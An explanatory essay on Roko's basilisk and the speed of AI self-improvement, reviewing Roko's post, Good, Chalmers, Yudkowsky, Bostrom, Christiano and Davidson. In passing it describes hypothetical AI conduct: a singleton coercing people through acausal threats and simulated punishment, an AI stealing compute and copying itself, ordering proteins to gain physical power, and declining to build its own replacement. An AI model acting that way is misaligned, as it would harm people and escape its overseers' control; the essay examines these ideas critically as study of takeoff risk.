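# The technological singularity in Roko's basilisk: how fast could AI improve itself?

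## The basilisk scenario and the singularity it assumes

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for having done too little to bring it into existence. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 to LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. The AI is benevolent and cannot reach into the past. The threat works, if at all, because people in the present guess what the AI will do and give money out of fear. The scenario is named after the mythical reptile whose glance kills because, on Roko's reasoning, merely hearing the argument puts a person in more danger.

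Most writing about the basilisk concerns the threat, which assumes that AI will improve itself until one system has no rivals and has resources to spare. Roko took this assumption for granted. Economists and AI researchers disagree about it, and much of their disagreement is about how fast AI could improve.

### What Roko wrote

The day before, Roko had posted a complaint about the social downsides of altruism. Someone who gives most of their income to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe) looks odd to friends and may lose a partner over it. According to RationalWiki's entry *Roko's basilisk*, this had been a problem for some donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit Yudkowsky had co-founded to work on safe superintelligence.

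The post of 23 July, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", offered a way out. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch, so a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. If that person has firmly resolved to donate the winnings, some version of them pays in full, and the other versions can stop feeling guilty. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

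The basilisk was one part of this larger scheme. Roko wrote that "if a positive singularity does occur, the resultant singleton may have precommitted to punish" every potential donor who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income. Precommitting means binding oneself in advance to carry out the punishment, even when there is nothing left to gain from it. Roko thought the prospect of punishment would push people to give more and so raise the chances of a good outcome. He imagined a later world of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for many of those who had tried to help, "say, the least generous half". He thought that giving more out of fear would not protect people, because such an AI would be even more likely to punish someone who had thought the matter through. He granted that this would be unjust.

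Roko was criticizing a particular design. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. An AI with that goal would give high priority to preventing catastrophe, and Roko argued that this would lead it to threaten the very people working on the problem. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, he concluded that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values. His own comment under the post was milder. When another user remarked that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob to the institute's gates than donations, Roko replied "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks", and suggested a different goal for the AI, one that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". At least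 in that comment, he did not object to building a superintelligence with other goals.

Many retellings reverse this. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, collected several in which Roko urges everybody to appease the coming machine, and attributed the mistake to a logical error. Roko made a conditional claim, that if we build this AI, it will punish ungenerous donors. Someone who thinks the AI is coming regardless might conclude that they had better donate, but Roko found the punishment unacceptable and concluded that we had better not build it. Bensinger worked for the institute whose plans Roko was attacking, so he had some stake in how the story was told, but the pitchfork comment shows Roko's position without relying on his account. Bensinger also noted that the people who describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it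 to raise funds.

The confusion began after Yudkowsky deleted the post within about four hours and kept the subject off LessWrong for some five years, although he thought the threat would not work. During that time RationalWiki was the main place to read about it, and its editors had trouble reconstructing the argument. They compared it to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is so large, though their entry also records that Roko wanted to point out a flaw in the CEV proposal. The reversed version still circulates. A blog post from July 2026, *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, presents the basilisk as a sincere "belief" in an AI that is "threatening to punish you for not working hard enough to make it exist". Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes the singleton sentence accurately but leaves out what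 Roko wanted to prove with it, and attributes Roko's own remark about a colleague's nightmares to Yudkowsky. To identify what the scenario assumes, readers have to separate the 2010 text from what later writers added.

### Three claims under the name "singularity"

Roko's sentence doesn't define "singularity". The Alignment Forum interprets it as an intelligence explosion, which is very likely right, since Roko describes a single AI coming out of it. But the word already had other meanings in 2010. Yudkowsky had distinguished three meanings in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, and they are easy to confuse.

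The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his argument doesn't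 depend on the date.

Good's argument doesn't give a rate either, and "unquestionably" looks too strong. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale (a large simplification) and each machine designed a successor 50% more capable than itself. After ten rounds, capability would have grown nearly 58-fold. Now suppose improvements get harder to find, so that the gain halves each round, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on. The loop never stops, but capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level. The length of a round matters just as much. Ten rounds take ten years if each takes a year, but if the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within two years. Good's premises are compatible with all of these cases, so the loop alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, let alone a fast one.

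In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. From then on, he argued, the old models of the future would be useless, because minds that humans cannot second-guess would be making the important decisions. Vinge cited Good and also expected a runaway, but his argument about prediction doesn't depend on one, since a superintelligence that took a century to arrive would be as hard to second-guess as one that took a week.

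For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity is a period of very steep progress near the end of a long curve. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) rests on the idea that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. Kurzweil put the singularity at 2045 by extending trends such as the falling price of computation. In his account, the acceleration began long before computers, when humans did all the designing. His method is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view of the singularity as a limit on foresight, because someone who can extend the curve smoothly past 2045 and describe life afterward hasn't reached that limit.

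A person can consistently accept one of these and reject the other two. An economist might expect runaway progress in AI once machines do the research, but think that the long historical curve is an artefact of which inventions Kurzweil chose to plot. Someone else might doubt that progress will run away but agree that nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do.

The basilisk scenario needs an AI that gets far ahead of everyone else, so it depends on Good's claim or something close to it. Kurzweil's claim would not be enough, because if all technology is speeding up everywhere at once, there is no particular reason for a single system to end up in charge. Vinge's claim, taken at full strength, works against the scenario, because Roko's donors have to predict how a superintelligence will treat them. RationalWiki's editors list the assumption that people can do this among those they find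 hardest to accept, and compare it to an ant modelling a human.

### Takeoff and the singleton

Recursive self-improvement drives Good's explosion. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. This loop might run inside one program that rewrites its own code, or across a company whose AI systems write the software and run the experiments for its next model.

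Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual task. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, which he argued depends on how much effort goes into improving the system and how hard the system is to improve.

| Takeoff | How long it lasts |
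|---|---|
| Fast | minutes to days |
| Moderate | months to a few years |
| Slow | decades or more |

The boundaries are rough, and a takeoff of several weeks or of ten years falls between the rows. Some later writers also use the labels differently, calling a takeoff "slow" when they expect it to be over within a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from when it starts. Someone can believe that human-level AI is thirty years off and will then become superintelligent over a weekend, while someone else expects human-level AI next year but thinks it will take several more decades to become superintelligent. People who argue about whether AI is "coming fast" are often talking about different things, some about when the takeoff will start and others about how long it will last.

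"Singleton" is also Bostrom's word. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006) he used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a world government or a machine. In Roko's post, the singleton is a superintelligent AI that no rival can oppose.

### What has to be true

The scenario rests on five premises. Roko stated some, later writers supplied others, and one remains implicit, though the scenario fails without it.

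1. **An intelligence explosion happens.** This is in the post, as a condition: "if a positive singularity does occur". Retellings tend to drop the "if". RationalWiki's superintelligence is "hypothetical, but inevitable", and in The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, Roko asks what we should do given that we are certain of the singularity.

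2. **One AI ends up without rivals.** This too is in the post, packed into the words "resultant singleton". In that sentence Roko gave no reason why the singularity should leave one AI standing and not several, or several thousand.

3. **Its resources make punishment cheap.** This one is inferred. Roko didn't discuss cost, but a world of plenty for most people and a living hell for a large group of donors suggests an AI with a great deal to spend. Retellings raise the bill. RationalWiki's paraphrase has the AI building simulations of people, first to predict them and then to punish them, and Felton quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar on an AI that might recreate "a simulation of you to torture for all eternity". The bigger the punishment, the more the scenario depends on its costing the AI next to nothing.

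4. **Earlier arrival saves lives, and donors can hasten it.** Here the post and the retellings come apart. In the passage about the singleton Roko wrote about probability: donations "increase the chances of a positive singularity". The version about timing comes from later accounts. RationalWiki's paraphrase points out that more than 150,000 people die every day, so that each day without the AI costs lives it could have saved, and the Alignment Forum's entry likewise has the AI wanting to exist as soon as possible.

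5. **The AI carries out a threat that people foresaw.** This is in the post, hedged with "may have precommitted". It is an acausal threat, one that is meant to work because the victim predicts the threatener's behaviour, although no message passes between them. The AI never contacts the donor. The donor imagines the AI, works out that it would punish, and pays.

The two versions of the fourth premise can lead the AI to favor different donors. A donor who funds careful safety research might make a good outcome more likely but delay it, while one who funds faster AI might bring the date forward and make the outcome worse. Roko's AI would reward the first donor. An AI that counts daily deaths might prefer the second, at least if it looks only at the world in which things happened to turn out well. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay comes to about 55 million lives.

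The scenario requires all five premises to be true. If each had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the scenario's probability would be about 3%. I don't think anyone should treat that figure as a serious estimate, but it shows how quickly the probability falls when a scenario depends on several plausible steps. A few months after his post, Roko put the chance of being harmed by such ideas at something like one in 500, which he did not consider very small.

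### Where speed comes in

Roko did not specify how fast the singularity would happen. His sentence is compatible with a singularity that takes a weekend or fifty years, as long as it produces a singleton. But the length of the takeoff affects how believable each premise is.

Shortages of chips or electricity, government intervention, or increasingly difficult research could stop an intelligence explosion partway if it lasted decades, but there would be almost no time for any of these if it lasted three days.

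Speed probably matters most for whether there is a single winner. Suppose the leading AI project is two months ahead of the next one. If takeoff lasts three days, the leader finishes nearly two months before its rival begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the two go through almost all of it together, and it's hard to see why either should end up alone. But an AI that becomes superintelligent in three days has, at first, only the computers and power stations that people had already built. After a slow takeoff there may be far more of everything, though spread among many owners.

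In a fast takeoff, donors can contribute only beforehand, because the machines carry out the later improvements themselves. According to RationalWiki, the novelist Charles Stross bases an objection on this. If a superintelligence grows out of a simple "seed" program through repeated self-improvement, people alive today have only a very indirect part in its existence, and blaming them for its late arrival would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for what he did. In a slow takeoff, people keep working on AI for decades while it improves, so it makes more sense to say that a particular person sped things up or held them back.

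The threat also depends on what people can know in advance. In a slow takeoff, they could study the AI's design and conduct as it developed. The AI could also tell them what it wanted, so it would not need a threat that works without communication. In a fast takeoff, nobody meets the AI until it is already superintelligent, and a donor in 2010, or today, can only guess about a system that doesn't yet exist.

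## The case for a takeoff within days or months

Anyone who expects a takeoff within days or months has to argue that Good's loop of self-improvement would run away, which Good never showed, and that it would do so quickly. The philosopher David Chalmers made the most careful argument for the first claim, and Yudkowsky has done most of the work on the second.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. His "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the smartest human as the smartest human is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

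1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, superintelligence arrives before too long. Each is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a nuclear war or a decision to go no further.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

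The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't refine that method to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning has no such limit, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Companies build today's leading AI systems with machine learning, which makes the second premise the easiest of the premises to accept.

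The third premise is Good's loop. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer and the thesis holds, it can design something 10% more intelligent than anything its designer could have made, and so 10% more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same, and the gains compound. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, one of the figures Chalmers uses, reaching it takes 49 generations.

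Chalmers's argument is compatible with a new generation every year or every day, so forty-nine generations could take about half a century or seven weeks. By "soon after" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable and noted that some people would say days. His only reason for expecting the later steps to go faster is that an AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect a takeoff that counts as slow on Bostrom's scale.

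Chalmers also thought the proportionality thesis gave opponents their best chance. If each gain were half the size of the one before, for example, progress would level off even though the loop never stopped. He replied that even among humans, small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But this compares two people facing the same problem. It doesn't show whether building a better mind gets harder as the minds get better, which is what an opponent would claim.

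The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured, as Chalmers himself pointed out. If it is true on one scale, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. "Proportionate" therefore means little until somebody picks a scale on which a big number corresponds to a difference people would recognise as big.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's version of the argument came out of a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a takeoff as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. The two later published the exchange as a book, along with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

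In *Hard Takeoff*, one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky compared a bondholder who spends the interest and receives the same amount each year with one who uses it to buy more bonds, so the income grows. Human researchers resemble the first in that improving computers doesn't give them better brains. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be reinvesting. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to "peter out rapidly" or to "go FOOM", his term for runaway improvement. Steady improvement at a pace people could follow would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

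Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could calculate the path of a takeoff in advance, so one reader asked how he could call a slow one unlikely. He answered in the comments that human timescales cover only a narrow range of all possible speeds, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside it. Someone replied that humans build the AI, improve it for years and supply its parts, which ties its speed to the human timescale at the start. That seems right. The speed of AI progress isn't a random draw from all possible speeds, so Yudkowsky's argument needs a reason why it would leave the human range so abruptly.

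Another critic in the debate said that chip engineers already use computers to design computers, so the loop is nothing new. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much the pace of chip design would change if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received sealed machines from 2018. He admitted that he didn't know, but it was the right question, because a loop matters only to the extent that better tools make the next improvement come sooner.

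In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the quantity in dispute "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI or its makers can use thinking to get better algorithms, faster computers or more of them. These produce more thinking, which they can use to make further improvements. The returns are how much thinking each round produces.

He explained the threshold with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above. In Fermi's reactor, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes.

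He had that long because 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946, which is too low to sustain a chain reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late neutrons arrived. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky said that he wasn't arguing by analogy, since uranium isn't intelligent. But the pile illustrates the difference between how much each round produces and how long a round takes, which people tend to confuse. For an AI, rewriting code and renting more computers would be like prompt neutrons, and building a chip factory would be like delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky expected an AI to prefer quick investments even when each returned little. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour, with the proceeds reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold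 in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold in that time.

### A worked example

Suppose people make 100 improvements to an AI system, and each improvement triggers on average 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 further ones. Those trigger more at the same rate, and so on. The running totals, including the original 100, come to:

| Rounds | 0.8 further improvements each | 1.0 each | 1.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
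| 10 | 457 | 1,100 | 3,215 |
| 20 | 495 | 2,100 | 22,503 |
| 50 | 500 | 5,100 | about 5.5 million |

At 0.8, the chain has almost stopped after twenty rounds, and its total never passes 500. At the threshold of 1.0, nothing special happens to any single improvement, but the chain adds another 100 every round forever. At 1.2, the total after fifty rounds is more than a thousand times what it would have been at 1.0.

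The example leaves out how long a round takes. It also treats all improvements as equally valuable, although one might double a system's abilities and another might speed up a single calculation by 1%.

It also assumes a fixed multiplier, and the result is extremely sensitive to that assumption. If the multiplier starts at 1.2 but falls by 5% each round as the easy ideas run out, the rounds stop growing after the fourth and the total levels off at about 1,430. With a constant 1.2, the total would reach millions within fifty rounds. An early run of accelerating improvements is therefore weak evidence of a runaway.

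In practice, people keep contributing after the first round. If they add 100 improvements every round, a multiplier of 0.8 eventually gives 500 improvements a round, five times what people manage alone. A multiplier of 0.9 eventually gives ten times what people manage alone, and 0.99 gives a hundred times. AI could therefore greatly speed up research while staying below the threshold, and people inside an AI company might find it hard to tell whether AI had crossed it.

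### What Yudkowsky draws from evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for expecting the multiplier to be above one is the evolution of human intelligence. If each gain in intelligence were much harder to find than the last, the later steps should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. He saw no sign of this in the fossil record. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Judging from tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes, he thought progress looked steady or slightly accelerating.

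Brain size provides another clue. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain that saved the energy. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also pointed out that a fourfold increase is modest, so large gains in intelligence evidently don't require exponentially more hardware.

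Evolution managed this with a crude method. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a mutation that gives a 3% advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million, and has only a 6% chance of doing so. Smarter brains also didn't help design their successors. Yudkowsky argued that if blind selection of roughly constant strength could improve brains steadily, a mind that uses each gain to look for the next should improve faster and faster.

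The most obvious objection, which Yudkowsky considered at length, is that humans may outperform chimpanzees mostly because they have language, which lets knowledge accumulate across millions of people and many generations. A species can acquire language only once, and an AI trained on human writing already benefits from it. Yudkowsky agreed that our ancestors had crossed such thresholds but doubted that they had crossed all the important ones. Humans can't copy their skills into one another or rewrite their own brains, and he thought either ability might be another threshold.

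This is decent evidence against a sharp barrier just above human intelligence, but much weaker evidence for a multiplier well above one. All of it comes from a single lineage, and Yudkowsky conceded that we can infer very little about the actual numbers from brain sizes. Selection for intelligence probably also grew stronger over time, which would make the later steps look easier than they were. Survival is also a different test from AI research, since a species can keep getting better at outwitting its neighbours without getting near the point where new algorithms are hard to find. Nor can the fossil record show whether a takeoff could happen within days or months, because every step in it took hundreds of thousands of years.

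### Speed, copying and spare hardware

The argument for short rounds of self-improvement rests on the differences between software and brains. Neurons fire around a hundred times a second, while processors carry out billions of steps in the same time. In 1996 Yudkowsky tried to derive a singularity from this speed difference alone. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, each later doubling would take half as long as the one before, because the AI researchers would be running twice as fast. Chalmers quotes this calculation and notes that computing speed would become infinite within four years if physics allowed it.

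By 2013 Yudkowsky had given it up. He expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips, and thought an AI would spread to existing machines before waiting for new ones. He also accepted that a fast thinker may have to wait for the world. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking limits their work more often than equipment does. He compared a fast AI to a civilization shut in a box with a slow internet connection. It would plan every experiment carefully and put much of its effort into getting a better connection.

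Copying may be a bigger advantage than speed. Each human scientist needs decades of education, and nobody can duplicate the best ones. Yudkowsky's example was a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who voted on moves online. The team played much better than any member could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. AI players could have copied the strongest player's skill into all the others. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, and added a note that this substantially weakened the evidence.

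An AI could also take over existing hardware instead of building its own. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought computers had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think, so the right program might have enormous amounts of computing power available to it. An AI that needed only a small cluster could rent, buy or steal a thousand times as much computing power and run a thousand copies of itself within a week.

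This argument was more persuasive when AI research was a small field. Companies now train their leading systems on about as much hardware as they can afford, so less of it sits idle. Yudkowsky anticipated this possibility and admitted that an AI already using a large share of the available computers would be hard to scale up. But he thought it would probably also be running inefficient algorithms, and that fixing them would improve its performance across many machines. He said he was generally uncertain about the point.

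### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the same considerations into a single ratio:

> speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose 100 engineers raise a system's score by two points a month. Once the system can do the work of 100 engineers, progress doubles to four points a month. If its owners then rent enough computers to run ten copies, the total effort equals that of 1,100 engineers, and the score rises by 22 points a month, provided recalcitrance hasn't changed.

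Bostrom expected effort to jump for this reason. According to the LessWrong reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 6*, he thought a system near human level would first attract money and people. After a later "crossover", most of the effort would come from the system itself, so every gain in intelligence would increase the effort behind the next. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, partly because the owners could buy more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

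The ratio helps organize the argument, but we can't use it to predict whether improvement will speed up or slow down, because nobody has a direct measure of effort or resistance. If both rise elevenfold, the system in the example is back to two points a month, even with 1,100 engineers' worth of work going into it.

One participant in the reading group, also writing under *Superintelligence 6*, found the case for falling resistance weak, because spare hardware and unread text can each provide a boost only once and AI developers had probably already used up much of both. Language models have since strengthened this criticism, because they learn from vast amounts of text before they are anywhere near superintelligent. Without those boosts, the case for a fast takeoff depends on effort growing enormously and outpacing resistance.

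### Yudkowsky's view today

During the 2008 debate Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff was likely, and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He was less definite in his 2013 paper, where he wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". He was confident about what would come next partly because he saw a particular way for the AI to gain physical power. It would learn to predict how proteins fold, order custom proteins from a laboratory by email, and use them to build molecular machinery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, and no such machinery has followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is a narrow tool that doesn't make plans, but the main difficulty was evidently not in predicting protein structures.

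More recently, Yudkowsky has put less weight on speed. He and his colleague Nate Soares answer "Probably" to the title question of *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But their main claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us, "quickly or slowly".

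They still use the analogies of the nuclear pile and the chimpanzee. They argue that a human brain is roughly an enlarged chimpanzee brain with some changes to the wiring, yet only humans reached the moon, so small gains can add up to a sudden difference in what a mind can do. They don't claim to know where the next threshold lies. A model three or four times larger might cross it, or the field might need a new design and another decade of research. They agree that the advances so far haven't been enough, even though, by their own figures, which include an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years. Not knowing where the threshold lies is a reason to prepare early, as they argue, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long a takeoff would last.

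### What the case depends on

For AI to take off within days or months, rather than just reach superintelligence eventually, the returns on self-improvement have to stay high from human level to far beyond it, through many rounds after the easiest improvements are gone. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) criticizes Chalmers and Bostrom on this point, arguing that they rely on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

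The rounds also have to be short, so almost all of the gains must come from better software and existing computers. If the AI needs a new factory, a months-long training run or the result of a slow experiment every few rounds, the takeoff will take years even with the same returns.

The case for a fast takeoff requires that skill at designing AI bring other abilities with it. Chalmers pointed out that a system might keep getting better at programming without improving equally at science, war or persuasion. He thought the connection would probably be strong enough, since a very good designer could at least build other systems with the missing abilities, but he called it an open question.

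Finally, the process has to continue once it has begun. Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion. People might refuse to build the next system, or an AI might decline to design a successor that would replace it. He thought one system with a strong desire for a successor could overcome this if it came first, but the others might block it if it came later. Human refusal would also have to come in time. Yudkowsky thought governments take weeks or months to react, and a takeoff of a few days would be over by then.

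## The case for a fast but continuous acceleration

Many researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously think AI will speed up AI research slightly, then considerably, then enormously, with no point at which a weak system suddenly becomes a superintelligence. They don't expect this to happen in days, but it might still take only a year or two.

### World output as a yardstick

The usual definition of a gradual takeoff comes from *Arguments about fast takeoff*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He expected a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, uses a stricter definition that requires the four-year doubling to be complete before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year one.

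At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years takes 9% growth, in four years 19%, and in one year 100%. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore includes a period when the world economy grows nearly twice as fast as China's did during its boom. He thought going from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI would probably take years, rather than months or decades, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

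Christiano argued that somewhat weaker systems will come first and will already have transformed the world. If investors would pay for an AI that could take over the world, six months earlier it would have been worth paying half as much for one that could only make them very rich. He also addressed the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution didn't select apes for usefulness, so a slight change in something else could make them much more useful. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so they should make the easy improvements along the way.

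Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a forerunner with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. He also expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker AI from visibly raising economic growth before superintelligence arrived. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by world output, but a weaker one to gradual acceleration in AI research, because a company can use its own AI to write its code without a permit.

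World output can also surge while the technology improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with an economy whose output is human output plus AI output. The table assumes that human output stays constant and AI output grows by the same factor every year. It shows how much total output grows in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Growth of total output over the preceding four years | Takeoff by Christiano's definition |
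|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 185% | slow |
| 3-fold | 98% | fast, just barely |
| 5-fold | 33% | fast |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | fast |

AI output grows continuously in all of these cases. It starts too small to make a noticeable difference to the total, but with fast enough growth it goes from negligible to dominant in less than four years. Smooth technical progress is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

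### How AI would automate AI research

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has built several models of takeoff, avoided this problem by measuring what AI could do, whether or not anyone was using it. In a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, he defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated how much more "effective compute" the later system would need than the earlier one. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the quality of the algorithms, so a developer can increase it by buying chips or finding better algorithms.

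*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why progress along this path speeds up. Early systems help researchers a little, later ones help more, and systems near human level do most of the research themselves. This shortens the early stages slightly and the late stages far more.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI completes the tasks it can do almost instantly. Once it can do 20 of them, the project runs 1.25 times as fast. At 50 tasks it runs twice as fast, at 90 ten times as fast, and at 99 a hundred times as fast. If AI learns to do the tasks at a steady rate, the company would see modest gains for a long time and then very large ones, without any break in the trend.

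Full automation adds a second effect, because AI researchers can be copied. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems.

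These copies would look for better algorithms, some of which would let the company run more copies. Suppose its chips can run a million AI researchers, who discover how to do the same work with half the computation. The same chips can now run two million, and after another such discovery, four million. Six or seven halvings would multiply the workforce by about a hundred without any new chips. Other discoveries would make each copy smarter or faster. According to Chan and colleagues, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

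This is Good's loop operating inside a company, and small parts of it already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives minor examples of partial automation, including the use of AI to find better training methods, write code for new systems and run experiments to improve them.

It is less clear how much a larger workforce would help. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That sounds right, but having ten times as many researchers wouldn't necessarily speed progress up dramatically. A restaurant that cut its staff from ten cooks to one would serve far fewer meals, but if it hired ninety more, the number of stoves would limit how much they could add. A million copies of one system might also have many of the same ideas and miss many of the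 same mistakes.

### Three loops with different speeds

AI can improve more than its own algorithms. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, training data and ways of improving a trained model | the company tests the change and deploys it, or trains a new model |
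| Chip technology | the computing power each chip delivers | factories make the new chips and data centres install them |
| Chip production | the number of chips the world makes | companies build and equip new factories |

The software loop is the fastest because the company can immediately use an improved system for more research. Chan and colleagues point out that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Of the two hardware loops, chip design should usually be faster, since existing factories can often make a new design, while making many more chips requires building new factories.

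The loops can also combine. Forethought calls an explosion driven by software alone a "software intelligence explosion". Adding better chips makes it an "AI-technology" explosion, and adding greater chip production makes it a "full-stack" one. Most arguments for a takeoff within months depend on whether the software loop can keep accelerating by itself. If it can't, AI might still accelerate enormously through the other two loops, but people would have to put up buildings, connect power stations and ship machines along the way.

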